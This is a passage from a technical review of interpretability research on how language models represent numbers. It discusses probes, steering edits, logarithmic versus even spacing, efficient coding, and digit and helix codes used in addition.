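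To find the relevant directions, they used partial least squares regression (PLS), which, unlike PCA, uses the target quantity. PLS finds the direction along which activations covary most with the target, removes what that direction accounts for, and repeats on the remainder. In Llama 2 13B, seven such components explained 91 per cent of the variance in stated birth years. The figure was at least 79 per cent for the other properties, except elevation, where it was 43 per cent. Across the four models, two to six components were enough to reach 95 per cent of the best fit. When the answers were shuffled as a control, PLS found nothing predictive.

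Heinzerling and Inui describe the result as a low-dimensional subspace, but seven components need not mean seven dimensions of number. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) explain in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* that when predictors are correlated, PLS can need several components to recover a quantity that depends on only one weighted sum of them. The fitted model predicts a birth year with a single weighted sum, however many components it uses. The component count is therefore compatible with a single direction but is not evidence for one.

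They edited hidden states by pushing them along one component at a time, across five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name. The strength of the push ranged from −1 to 1, on a scale set by the range of values in the training data. The table shows some of Llama 2 13B's answers.

| Push | Popper's birth year, component 1 | Popper's birth year, component 5 | Population of Zittau, component 1 |
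|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0 (no edit) | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |

Larger pushes mostly give later years, although between −0.4 and −0.7 on component 1 the model gave 1619 before returning to the nineteenth century. Across 100 people not used to fit the directions, the average rank correlation between the push and the stated birth year was 0.84. It was 0.88 for elevation, the property that PLS predicted worst, and only 0.65 for population.

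The edits also changed answers to other questions. Editing birth year moved stated death years in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.68, which is partly reasonable because a person's birth and death years are related. But in Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property the researchers meant to change and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that different properties in this model may share a general small-to-large direction. In the 13B model, the gap was wider, with averages of 0.85 and 0.58.

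### Comparing two people

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use such directions for reasoning as well as recall. They gave Llama 3 8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and similar questions about death years and latitudes. Five PLS components explained more than 80 per cent of the variance in each property. The researchers then shifted the hidden state of the second name along the first component and counted how often the model's answer changed.

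This changed many more answers about birth and death years than a push in a random direction did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. The effect on birth-year questions also appeared in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For latitude, it changed only slightly more answers than a random push, perhaps because the model could barely do the task and got only 56 per cent of answers right.

This is evidence that the direction affects comparisons. It is weaker evidence that the direction works as a number line, because the measure counts every changed answer, whereas moving Messi's birth later should change answers only from no to yes. El-Shangiti and colleagues also note that their results depend heavily on the size of the push, which they did not fully explore. Even a perfect result wouldn't show how the numbers are spaced, since comparison only requires a code that preserves order.

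### Order without even spacing

Heinzerling and Inui call a representation monotonic if hidden states for larger quantities lie further along a common direction. Any function that always rises meets this definition, including both n and log n.

Birth years are a poor test of whether a model represents numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Between 1900 and 1999, the slope of log n falls by only about 5 per cent. Even between 1500 and 2000, a straight line explains about 99.9 per cent of the variance in log n, so a probe that explains 91 per cent of the variance in stated years can't be used to distinguish the two scales. AlQuabeh and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the study of comparisons, raise this objection to both PLS studies. They add that PLS is a poor way to measure spacing because it fits its directions to the target values.

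Their own retest of birth years is inconclusive. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they divided the data into four equally sized groups and found that the gaps between successive groups shrank by about half each time, which they read as compression. But if each group held the same number of people, the earliest group probably spanned far more years than the latest, so the gaps would shrink even on an evenly spaced line.

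Population covers a wide enough range to distinguish the two scales. If the line is evenly spaced, each equal step should add the same number of people. In the Zittau example, the first step up added about 10 million, the step from 0.4 to 0.5 added 6.2 billion, and the next five added nothing. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the activation space is "not linear in this direction". Successive answers are closer to having equal ratios than equal differences, but they also settle on familiar figures, such as the populations of China and the world, so the training data may have shaped the steps as much as any internal scale did.

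### Tests since 2024

The birth-year direction has partly passed a stricter test. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (*Pretty Linear Liars*, 2026) fitted several directions in Llama 2 7B using 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. For pairs of people, they replaced the first person's position along a direction with the second person's, then checked whether the model's predicted birth decade for the first person changed to the second person's.

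A probe with no penalty on its weights fitted the data best, but edits along its direction had no effect, leaving the mean squared error at 13.7. With the penalty that made edits work best, the error fell to 7.1. A direction trained to make the edits succeed reduced it to 6.4 and lay only 26 degrees from the penalised probe's direction. The small angle supports the view that the model uses something close to a single birth-year direction. But a mean squared error of 6.4 still corresponds to a typical error of about two and a half decades. Some of this error may arise because the model hasn't learned the second person's birth year.

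These results suggest another reason why Zhu and colleagues' exact edits failed. The best penalty here was 100,000 times larger than theirs, although the models and tasks differ. A weakly penalised probe can have such large weights that a tiny push changes its reading. The push Zhu and colleagues calculated may have been too small to affect the model.

Other recent studies cast doubt on whether the line is straight. This is separate from how the numbers are spaced, since a log-compressed code can also lie along a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sums about people's ages. They measured how far apart the model's answer probabilities were for different ages and compared these distances with distances between hidden states. The correlation was only 0.36 when they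 measured hidden-state distances in a straight line, but 0.999 when they measured them along a fitted curve. The second figure is partly expected, since two distances that both accumulate along the same ordered list will usually correlate strongly.

Their steering results are better evidence. Moving a hidden state in a straight line from one age to another made probability jump between ages that were not neighbours, while following the curve took it through the ages in order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model that had inferred the mean of a bell-shaped distribution. Steering the mean from 300 towards 700 in a straight line made the model's predictions much too spread out by the time they reached 500. Wurgaft and colleagues worked at layer 28 of 32, where the hidden state is already close to becoming an output token, so their curve may not describe the earlier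 layers that Heinzerling and Inui edited.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found a curve representing release year in the hidden states halfway through Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. Linear probes can read the year from these hidden states. They can also read other functions of the year, some more accurately than the year itself, and combinations of these functions roughly separate one decade from another. Moving hidden states along the curve changed the release years the model gave. A curved representation can therefore contain a straight direction for the year, alongside directions for other quantities that later layers could also read with a weighted sum. Editing along the year direction alone changes the year that a linear probe reads, but doesn't make the matching changes in the other dimensions.

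## The case for a logarithmic number line

A network that keeps numbers in order along one direction could still space them in many ways. The argument for logarithmic spacing is that small numbers occur in text far more often than large ones, and a system with limited capacity does best to devote most of it to the most common cases. If the frequency of a number n is proportional to 1/n, this policy leads to a logarithmic scale.

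### From frequency to spacing

Neuroscientists call this idea efficient coding. In *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014) worked it out for a population of N tuned neurons that can fire R spikes per second on average. The population encodes a quantity n, which occurs with probability p(n). They asked how best to distribute the neurons and spikes over the possible values of n.

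Two functions describe the distribution. The density d(n) is the number of neurons per unit of n that prefer values near n, and where density is high, each neuron is also more narrowly tuned. The gain g(n) is how strongly those neurons fire at their peak. Precision near n, measured by a quantity called Fisher information, is then roughly proportional to d(n)²g(n). Ganguli and Simoncelli maximise a lower bound on the information that the firing carries about n, which comes down to maximising

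∫ p(n) log[d(n)² g(n)] dn

while the density adds up to N and the average gain stays at R.

An extra neuron near n raises this total by an amount proportional to p(n)/d(n). If this ratio were higher at some values than at others, moving neurons towards those values would increase the total, so at the best allocation the ratio must be the same everywhere. That gives d(n) = N·p(n). By similar reasoning, the gain is constant.

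Each neuron therefore covers an equal share of the probability. The position of n on the internal scale is the number of neurons that prefer smaller values. If p(n) = c/n, starting from 1, that number is

D(n) = N ∫₁ⁿ (c/t) dt = Nc ln n,

which is a logarithmic scale. For numbers from 1 to 1,000, a third of the neurons would prefer values between 1 and 10, a third between 10 and 100, and a third between 100 and 1,000. The smallest difference the population can detect is proportional to 1/p(n), and so to n, which is Weber's law. (The range has to end somewhere, because the integral of 1/n has no finite limit.)

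The answer depends on the population's goal and the type of neuron. If the population instead minimises its average squared discrimination threshold, the threshold at n is proportional to p(n) to the power −1/4. With frequencies of 1/n, a number ten times as large would have a threshold only 1.8 times as large. *Bayesian efficient coding* adds more possible goals. For neurons whose firing only rises with n, the best density still follows p(n), but the thresholds also depend on how likely a larger number is.

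### The prediction for web text

To test whether real text meets the condition, Cacioli counted about six million mentions of integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Frequency fell in proportion to n^−0.77, less steeply than 1/n. If the density of numbers along the line followed this frequency, n would sit at a position proportional to n^0.23. But when Cacioli fitted a power of n to the distances between hidden states for 26 numbers, the exponent was about 0.01, which is almost exactly logarithmic.

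On a logarithmic scale, the step from 100 to 1,000 is as long as the step from 1 to 10. It is 1.05 times as long with an exponent of 0.01, 2.9 times as long with an exponent of 0.23, and 100 times as long on an evenly spaced scale. The theory correctly predicts strong compression but gets the amount wrong. Cacioli argues that it gives approximately logarithmic spacing for any frequency exponent from 0.5 to 1.5. But under Ganguli and Simoncelli's formula, the step from 100 to 1,000 would be ten times as long as the step from 1 to 10 for a frequency exponent of 0.5, and a tenth as long for 1.5.

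The choice of text may be one reason for the gap. OpenWebText stands in for the models' training data, which their developers have not released. If number frequencies in the training data are more nearly proportional to 1/n, the predicted spacing would be closer to logarithmic.

A difference in goals could also explain the gap, because developers train language models to predict the next token and the derivation assumes a different goal. Ganguli and Simoncelli's general solution covers a family of goals, and a frequency exponent of 0.77 would give a spacing exponent of 0.01 under one close to maximising information. The gap therefore doesn't refute efficient coding. But if researchers can choose the goal after seeing the result, the theory predicts little beyond some degree of compression.

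How the exponent was measured may also contribute. The derivation determines only how quickly the code changes between neighbouring numbers. Distances between numbers that are far apart also depend on how widely the neurons are tuned, as *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains. Cacioli fitted the exponent to all 325 pairs of numbers, most of them far apart.

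Cacioli suggests two further reasons why models compress numbers more than brains do. Models lack the energy limits that constrain brains, and they have to fit numbers into the same hidden state as everything else about a word. These reasons are in tension, since the first attributes the extra compression to fewer limits and the second to less room, and a network with no limits would not need to compress.

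### Groups of numbers around powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues measured the spacing in six models. They used groups of numbers centred on powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020, with 1 to 20 as the first group. Each prompt gave three examples of a number repeated after an equals sign, followed by a new number and an equals sign. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign and kept only the numbers the model then copied correctly.

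They projected the hidden states onto a single line, using either PCA, which ignores the values of the numbers, or PLS, which uses them. Their scaling index describes how the gaps between successive group averages change. An index of 1 means the gaps stay equal from one power of ten to the next, which is logarithmic spacing. Below 1, the gaps shrink, so compression is stronger than logarithmic. A line on which the numbers are evenly spaced has an index of 10. If positions are proportional to n^k, the index is 10^k, so the efficient-coding prediction for web text is about 1.7.

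As a control, they repeated the procedure with random strings of letters matched in length to the tokenized numbers. The table gives results for the layer where the first component explained the most variance (for PCA) or where the fit was best (for PLS). "Order" is the rank correlation between position on the line and the number's size, or the corresponding value for letters.

| Model | Numbers, PCA: order | Numbers, PCA: index | Letters, PCA: order | Letters, PCA: index | Numbers, PLS: index |
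|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 1.93 |

With PCA, every index is far below 10, so none of the models spaces these numbers evenly along the first component. Only Mistral has spacing very close to logarithmic and also keeps the numbers in good order. Its index corresponds to an exponent of about 0.02, similar to the one Cacioli found. In Pythia and GPT-2, each gap is little more than half as long as the one before. The index for Llama 3.1 means little, because the numbers are poorly ordered at that layer. All six values are below the 1.7 expected from web text, so this study also finds more compression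 than the theory predicts.

PLS gives a higher index in every model, which fits AlQuabeh and colleagues' objection to using it to measure spacing. PCA avoids that problem, but its first component might follow the string's length rather than its value.

The results for letter strings suggest that the component could reflect length rather than magnitude. Letter strings have no magnitude, yet in Pythia they line up almost as well as the numbers and have almost the same index. They also line up well in Mistral. AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that the first component explains more of the variance for numbers (31 to 60 per cent) than for letters (16 to 24 per cent), so length is unlikely to explain the whole result. But the choice of groups makes length harder to rule out. Each group straddles a power of ten, so the average digit count rises by almost exactly one from group to group. A component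 that followed only digit count would have an index of about 1, the value that is supposed to indicate a logarithmic number line.

### Distances among 26 numbers

Cacioli compared the candidate scales using distances between hidden states, without first projecting them onto a line. The comparison used 26 numbers: 1 to 9, the tens from 10 to 90, 15, 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Most of the larger ones are round, which can affect the result. Each number appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 70 is a quantity". Cacioli averaged the hidden states at the number's last token over the five sentences, then measured the straight-line distance and the cosine distance between every pair of numbers. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two hidden states.

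The main test covered the later half of the layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Logarithmic distances fitted better than evenly spaced ones at all 16 layers in both models, on both measures. At Llama's best layers, logarithmic distances explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variance, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for evenly spaced ones. In the RSA comparison, the rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic distances and 0.51 to 0.69 for evenly spaced ones.

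Logarithmic spacing was also the better fit at all 14 layers tested in Qwen2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later as a third model family, though the fit was weaker. The version of Llama 3 without instruction training fitted at least as well as the instruction-trained version, so the spacing arises during the initial training on text. These results don't show that a model uses the spacing, and in Cacioli's tests the layers where it was clearest had little effect on comparisons.

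Logarithmic distances also fitted better than evenly spaced ones for durations from one second to a year and for lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. These results are harder to interpret because the stimuli mixed units. The hidden states for equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than those for different quantities in the same unit. Some of the apparent logarithmic spacing may therefore come from the units, since seconds, minutes, hours and days are very roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

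Word frequency could also make hidden states look logarithmic. If a number's frequency follows a power law, the logarithm of its frequency falls linearly with log n, so hidden states that reflected only token frequency would appear to follow a logarithmic scale. To check this, Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar probability. Distances between the nouns' hidden states correlated only weakly with frequency (0.04 to 0.17) and much more strongly with meaning (0.41 to 0.66). Frequency alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless it affects hidden states differently for numbers than for nouns.

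The same hidden states also give a rough measure of noise. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how much the hidden state for each number varied across the five sentences. This spread was predicted to grow in proportion to the number, as variability does in animals' judgements of magnitude, but it shrank. The decline was slight over the whole hidden state, where the spread was proportional to between n^−0.03 and n^−0.05. It was steeper along the main axis, where the fitted spread at 1,000 in the two instruction-trained models was about a quarter of the spread at 1. Cacioli concludes that learning from text reproduces the spacing found in brains but not the noise.

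But Weber's law requires noise to grow with quantity only if the scale is evenly spaced. On a logarithmic scale the noise should be constant, and the spread measured over the whole hidden state is nearly constant.

The steeper decline along the main axis could help explain the gap between the two exponents. With a spacing exponent of 0.01, the step from one number to the next shrinks roughly as 1/n. Dividing that step by the spread along the main axis gives a sensitivity of about n^−0.8 in the instruction-trained models, close to the n^−0.77 that efficient coding predicts from web text. This agreement may be a coincidence, because variation across five fixed sentences is a poor substitute for random noise, and using the spread over the whole hidden state gives about n^−0.95 instead.

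### Comparing training corpora

If number frequencies shape the spacing, models trained on different text should space numbers differently. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, a study for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, using four training corpora whose contents are documented. They counted how often each integer from 0 to 10,000 appears in each corpus and fitted a power law to the frequencies. They then used PCA to measure compression in nine models trained on those corpora, none of which had instruction tuning.

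The models' number lines were less compressed where large numbers were relatively more common. Efficient coding predicts this direction, because a flatter frequency distribution gives a larger spacing exponent. Models with less compression also compared numbers more accurately.

This evidence is more direct than Cacioli's, because the frequencies come from text the models learned from. But the four corpora provide only four frequency distributions, so the nine models are not nine independent tests. The corpora also differ in other ways that might affect the number line. A causal test would require training otherwise identical models on text with altered number frequencies, which Cacioli names as the missing experiment.

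Training frequency also seems to matter for representations of things other than numbers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) found that linear representations of facts, such as which city is a country's capital, were strongly associated with how often the two names occurred together in the training data. This makes an effect on numbers more plausible, but the finding concerns whether a linear representation forms, not how values are spaced along it.

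### Digit count and token count

The main objection to the evidence for logarithmic spacing is that a model that represented only the length of a numeral would appear to have a roughly logarithmic number line. The number of digits in a whole number n is log₁₀ n rounded down, plus one, and token count grows the same way if the tokenizer gives each digit its own token. Among Cacioli's 26 numbers, digit count explains 86 per cent of the variance in log n.

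Token count is the easier of the two to rule out. In Llama 3, every number in the set except 1,000 is a single token, and restricting the analysis to single-token numbers changed the variance explained by only 0.006.

Cacioli compared digit count with logarithmic distance by estimating how much of the remaining variation in distance each explained once the other was accounted for. Logarithmic distance explained 55 to 63 per cent and digit count explained 8 to 15 per cent, so digit count contributes but can't account for the whole pattern. However, the analysis considered only the number of digits, not which digits two numbers share.

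In Cacioli's study of digit-count boundaries, the logarithmic fit depended heavily on which numbers were tested. For the numbers 4 to 20, the best rank correlation between logarithmic distance and hidden-state distance was between 0.60 and 0.92 in five instruction-trained models. For thirteen numbers from 70 to 130, it was only 0.14 to 0.44. Adding a fixed distance between two-digit and three-digit numbers raised these lower correlations to between 0.32 and 0.68.

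Some of that improvement comes from the size of the addition. In natural logs, 70 and 130 are 0.62 apart, while the fixed addition was 1, so the revised prediction was close to a simple split between two-digit and three-digit numbers. Still, the weak fit without the addition shows that logarithmic distance describes the arrangement of numbers around 100 poorly, even though it describes the broad layout from 1 to 1,000 well.

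Separate evidence also points to a mixture. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) examined the similarity that language models assign to every pair of integers from 0 to 999. A combination of logarithmic distance and edit distance described the pattern adequately. Edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other, so by this measure 100 is closer to 900 (one change) than to 99 (three changes).

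A stronger reply to the objection would use notations in which length does not follow magnitude. Cacioli planned to repeat the analysis with number words such as "forty-seven" but did not do so. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes that read log-magnitude from scientific notation as well as ordinary decimals, and 5.7 × 10^2 is as long as 5.7 × 10^8. This only partly answers the objection, because the exponent in scientific notation is the base-10 logarithm rounded down, so a probe could get most of log n from that one digit.

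## The case for digits and repeating cycles

On a number line, whether evenly spaced or compressed, a small disturbance moves a number to one of its neighbours. If a model added numbers using such a line, its answers would be off by 1 or 2 far more often than by 100. Language models tend to show the opposite pattern, which led Levy and Geva to suspect that the models represent each number as separate digits.

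### Sums that miss by tens and hundreds

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 additions of seven numbers, with totals under 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which comes to 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o made similar mistakes when adding 15 numbers. Llama 3 produces any total under 1,000 as one token, so the pattern can't come from writing out the answer a digit at a time.

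In a second test, Llama 3 had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. If the model showed the distance effect found in people and animals, 121 and 221 would be easier to compare than 121 and 122. But it was wrong on 8 per cent of the pairs that differed in the hundreds digit, 3 per cent for the tens and 6 per cent for the units.

Faulty carrying could also produce errors like these. Adding seven numbers column by column can produce a carry as large as 6, and a wrong carry shifts the total by a multiple of 10 or 100. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models represent the digits of a total poorly when looking one digit ahead isn't enough to work out a carry. If carrying is the cause, the fault is in the procedure rather than in how the model encodes the inputs, although a procedure that carries still has to work with digits.

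In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested the carrying explanation on GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters. Of GPT-J's wrong answers to sums of two numbers below 100, 46 per cent were 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high. The answers that were 10 too low did not come mainly from sums that needed a carry, as they should have if the model was failing to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the model's last step. GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly.

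### Reading a number one digit at a time

To look for digits directly, Levy and Geva ran Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the numbers up to 2,000. They trained a separate probe for each digit position, layer and number base. Each probe is a matrix P with two rows, which turns a hidden state h into a point on a plane. For base b, training chooses P to minimise the sum over the training numbers of

‖P h − (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))‖²,

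where t is the digit in question. To read a digit from a new hidden state, they took the angle of the point P h and multiplied it by b/2π. They trained on 1,800 numbers, tested on the other 200, and counted a reading as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the average accuracy from layer 3 onwards, as Levy and Geva report it for selected bases.

| Base | Digits needed for 1,999 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
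|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 13% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 9 | 4 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 92% |
| 11 | 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 1 | under 1% | under 1% |

Bases 9 and 11 are the fairest comparison for base 10, because they need the same number of digits. Smaller bases are harder because the probe has more digits to get right. Base 5 probably does well because 5 divides 10, so a number's last k decimal digits determine its last k digits in base 5.

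The base 2,000 test treats the whole number as one point on a single circle. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for neighbouring digits in base 10, so a model could have a fairly good estimate of the whole number and still fail. The failure shows that a single circle is too imprecise for exact arithmetic, but not that the model has no estimate of magnitude.

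The digit probes for Llama 3 also decoded the number words "zero" to "fifty" correctly 69 per cent of the time at the best layer, without any training on number words. PCA gives weaker support. At layer 2 of Llama 3, the numbers from 0 to 999 form a half circle, with a smaller half circle for 0 to 99 at its edge. A half circle doesn't close on itself, so it could equally be a bent number line. The evidence for a cycle is better at layer 5, where the average hidden states for the ten possible tens digits form a circular pattern.

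### A line with circles around it

Each of these probes looks for one digit on its own circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a related code in which every circle turns with the whole number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the hidden state for a number a as

h(a) = C B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine values: a itself, and then cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted by regression, places these values in the hidden state. With one circle, the path of successive numbers is a helix, like a spiral staircase that rises as it turns. With four circles they call it a generalised helix.

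"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" measures how strongly GPT-J's hidden states repeat at each period and finds that 2, 5 and 10 stand out. It builds its helix from those periods and adds 100, partly because 100 was also strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The table shows how far apart some pairs of numbers are on each part of the helix.

| Pair | Line | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
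|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 and 38 | 1 | 180° | 72° | 36° | 3.6° |
| 37 and 42 | 5 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 18° |
| 37 and 47 | 10 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 36° |
| 37 and 87 | 50 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 180° |

The numbers 37 and 38 differ on all four circles, though only slightly on the one with period 100. Only that circle and the line separate 37 from 47, because the two numbers share the same position on the three shorter circles. If a model reads those three correctly but makes a small error on the longest, it is more likely to confuse 37 with 47 than with 38. This kind of code would therefore produce errors of 10.

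The period-10 circle is the same as a circle for the units digit. The period-100 circle differs from a tens-digit circle because it puts 39 next to 40, while a tens-digit circle puts all the numbers from 30 to 39 at one point. Levy and Geva's probe can hardly distinguish the two. If the period-100 circle is rotated by 16.2 degrees, every number lies within 16.2 degrees of the point for its tens digit, and the probe picks the correct digit for any number within 18 degrees of that point. High accuracy on the tens digit is therefore compatible with either code.

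To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used a modified form of activation patching. While the model processed a sum, they replaced the hidden state for the first number with the fitted helix's point for a different number, then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. For comparison, they instead inserted the new number's full hidden state, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, or a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the largest rise at any layer for addition and five other tasks.

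| Task | Full hidden state | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x, if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

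For addition, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the full hidden state, and the circles alone had 82 per cent. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so having nine adjustable components doesn't by itself explain the result. Removing the helix from GPT-J's hidden states harmed addition about as much as removing the hidden states entirely.

The helix did worse than PCA on three other tasks. One was to find x when x − a = 0, which only requires the model to repeat a. The model might do this by recognising the token, without using its magnitude or digits, so what the helix misses may not be about quantity. That explanation works less well for the other two tasks, division and multiplication by 1.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition but may use additional structure for other tasks.

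### The Clock procedure

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds by turning these circles like the hands of a clock. Much of the work happens in its MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer that process one token at a time. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model forms a helix for a and another for b, each at its own token.
2. A small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both to the last token.
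3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the scores of matching answers.

In the third step, the model adds the angles. For 37 + 48, the period-10 circle has 37 at 252 degrees and 48 at 288. The sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of the digit 5. On the period-100 circle, 133.2 and 172.8 degrees add to 306, the position of 85. The other two circles indicate an odd number and a multiple of five. The answer is 85, and the model needs no separate step for the carry. However, 185 has the same position as 85 on all four circles, so something else, such as the line or a longer cycle, has to exclude it. Many late neurons raise and lower the scores of answers in a cycle with a period of about 200.

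The evidence for the last two steps comes from patching at the final token. At some layers, a nine-value helix for a + b recovered more of the model's behaviour than 27 principal components. GPT-J still got 80 per cent of the problems right when the researchers fixed all but about 1 per cent of its MLP neurons at their average activity. The inputs to the neurons left unfixed rose and fell mainly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

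Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that adds the angles. It would have to use an identity such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which requires the model to multiply values from the two helices. The helix for a + b also fit less well in Llama 3.1 8B, and they think that model probably uses a modified procedure.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found cycles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama 3.1 8B. They traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP. The neurons fall into groups, each of which handles one period.

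The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the hidden state from this question into an ordinary sum, and the model answered 14. In such transfers it sometimes gave a number 100 too large, such as 114. Cycles with periods up to 100 can't distinguish 14 from 114, so this mistake is evidence that the model uses them. The cycles may not control the answer alone, since Feucht and colleagues had to make the edited cycles ten times stronger to change it.

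Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum. They ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 and on 261 + 512 = 773. Replacing the activity of only the units neurons in the first sum with their activity in the second should change the first answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps gave exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of sums for the units digit, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The rates in Llama 3 70B were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. Together, the three groups contained about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in an average layer of the 8B model.

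When the second sum involved a carry, the swap usually changed the units digit without carrying anything to the tens. For example, replacing the units activity in 347 + 231 with that from 347 + 415 made the model favour 572 over 582. This suggests that these neurons represent the tens as a separate digit, since a period-100 circle still pointing to 578 would favour 582, the nearest number ending in 2. The neurons lie in the middle and later layers, so the model might combine numbers on smooth cycles first and separate the digits only when it forms the answer.

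Baeumel and colleagues also suggest how their findings could fit an earlier proposal that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm. For example, one neuron might respond to even totals and another to totals from 900 to 999. In a small sample, parity neurons belonged to the units group and range neurons to the hundreds group. These heuristics may therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit procedure, though the researchers call this result preliminary.

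### Why exact arithmetic favours digits

Levy and Geva suggest that models use digits because digits resist noise. A 1 per cent error can turn 120 into 121 if a model stores the number as a position on a line, but if it stores the digits 1, 2 and 0 separately, a 1 per cent error in each changes none of them. When the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, so any error below 18 degrees disappears when a later layer rounds to the nearest digit.

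Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99, and it fitted closely, with an r² of 0.997. They then used the line to add pairs of numbers, summing their positions along it and taking the nearest number as the answer. For totals under 100, this method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. An r² of 0.997 over this range still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and rounding to the nearest number gives the right answer only when the error is below 0.5.

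A line also has to become more precise as the range grows, while a digit code can add another circle. Three circles with ten points each can distinguish 1,000 numbers while keeping neighbouring digits 36 degrees apart. On one circle, 1,000 numbers would be 0.36 degrees apart. But when noise does change a digit, the error may be 100 as easily as 1. A digit code therefore makes fewer but larger errors, which suits exact sums better than estimates, so a model that has to do both has a reason to keep a line as well.

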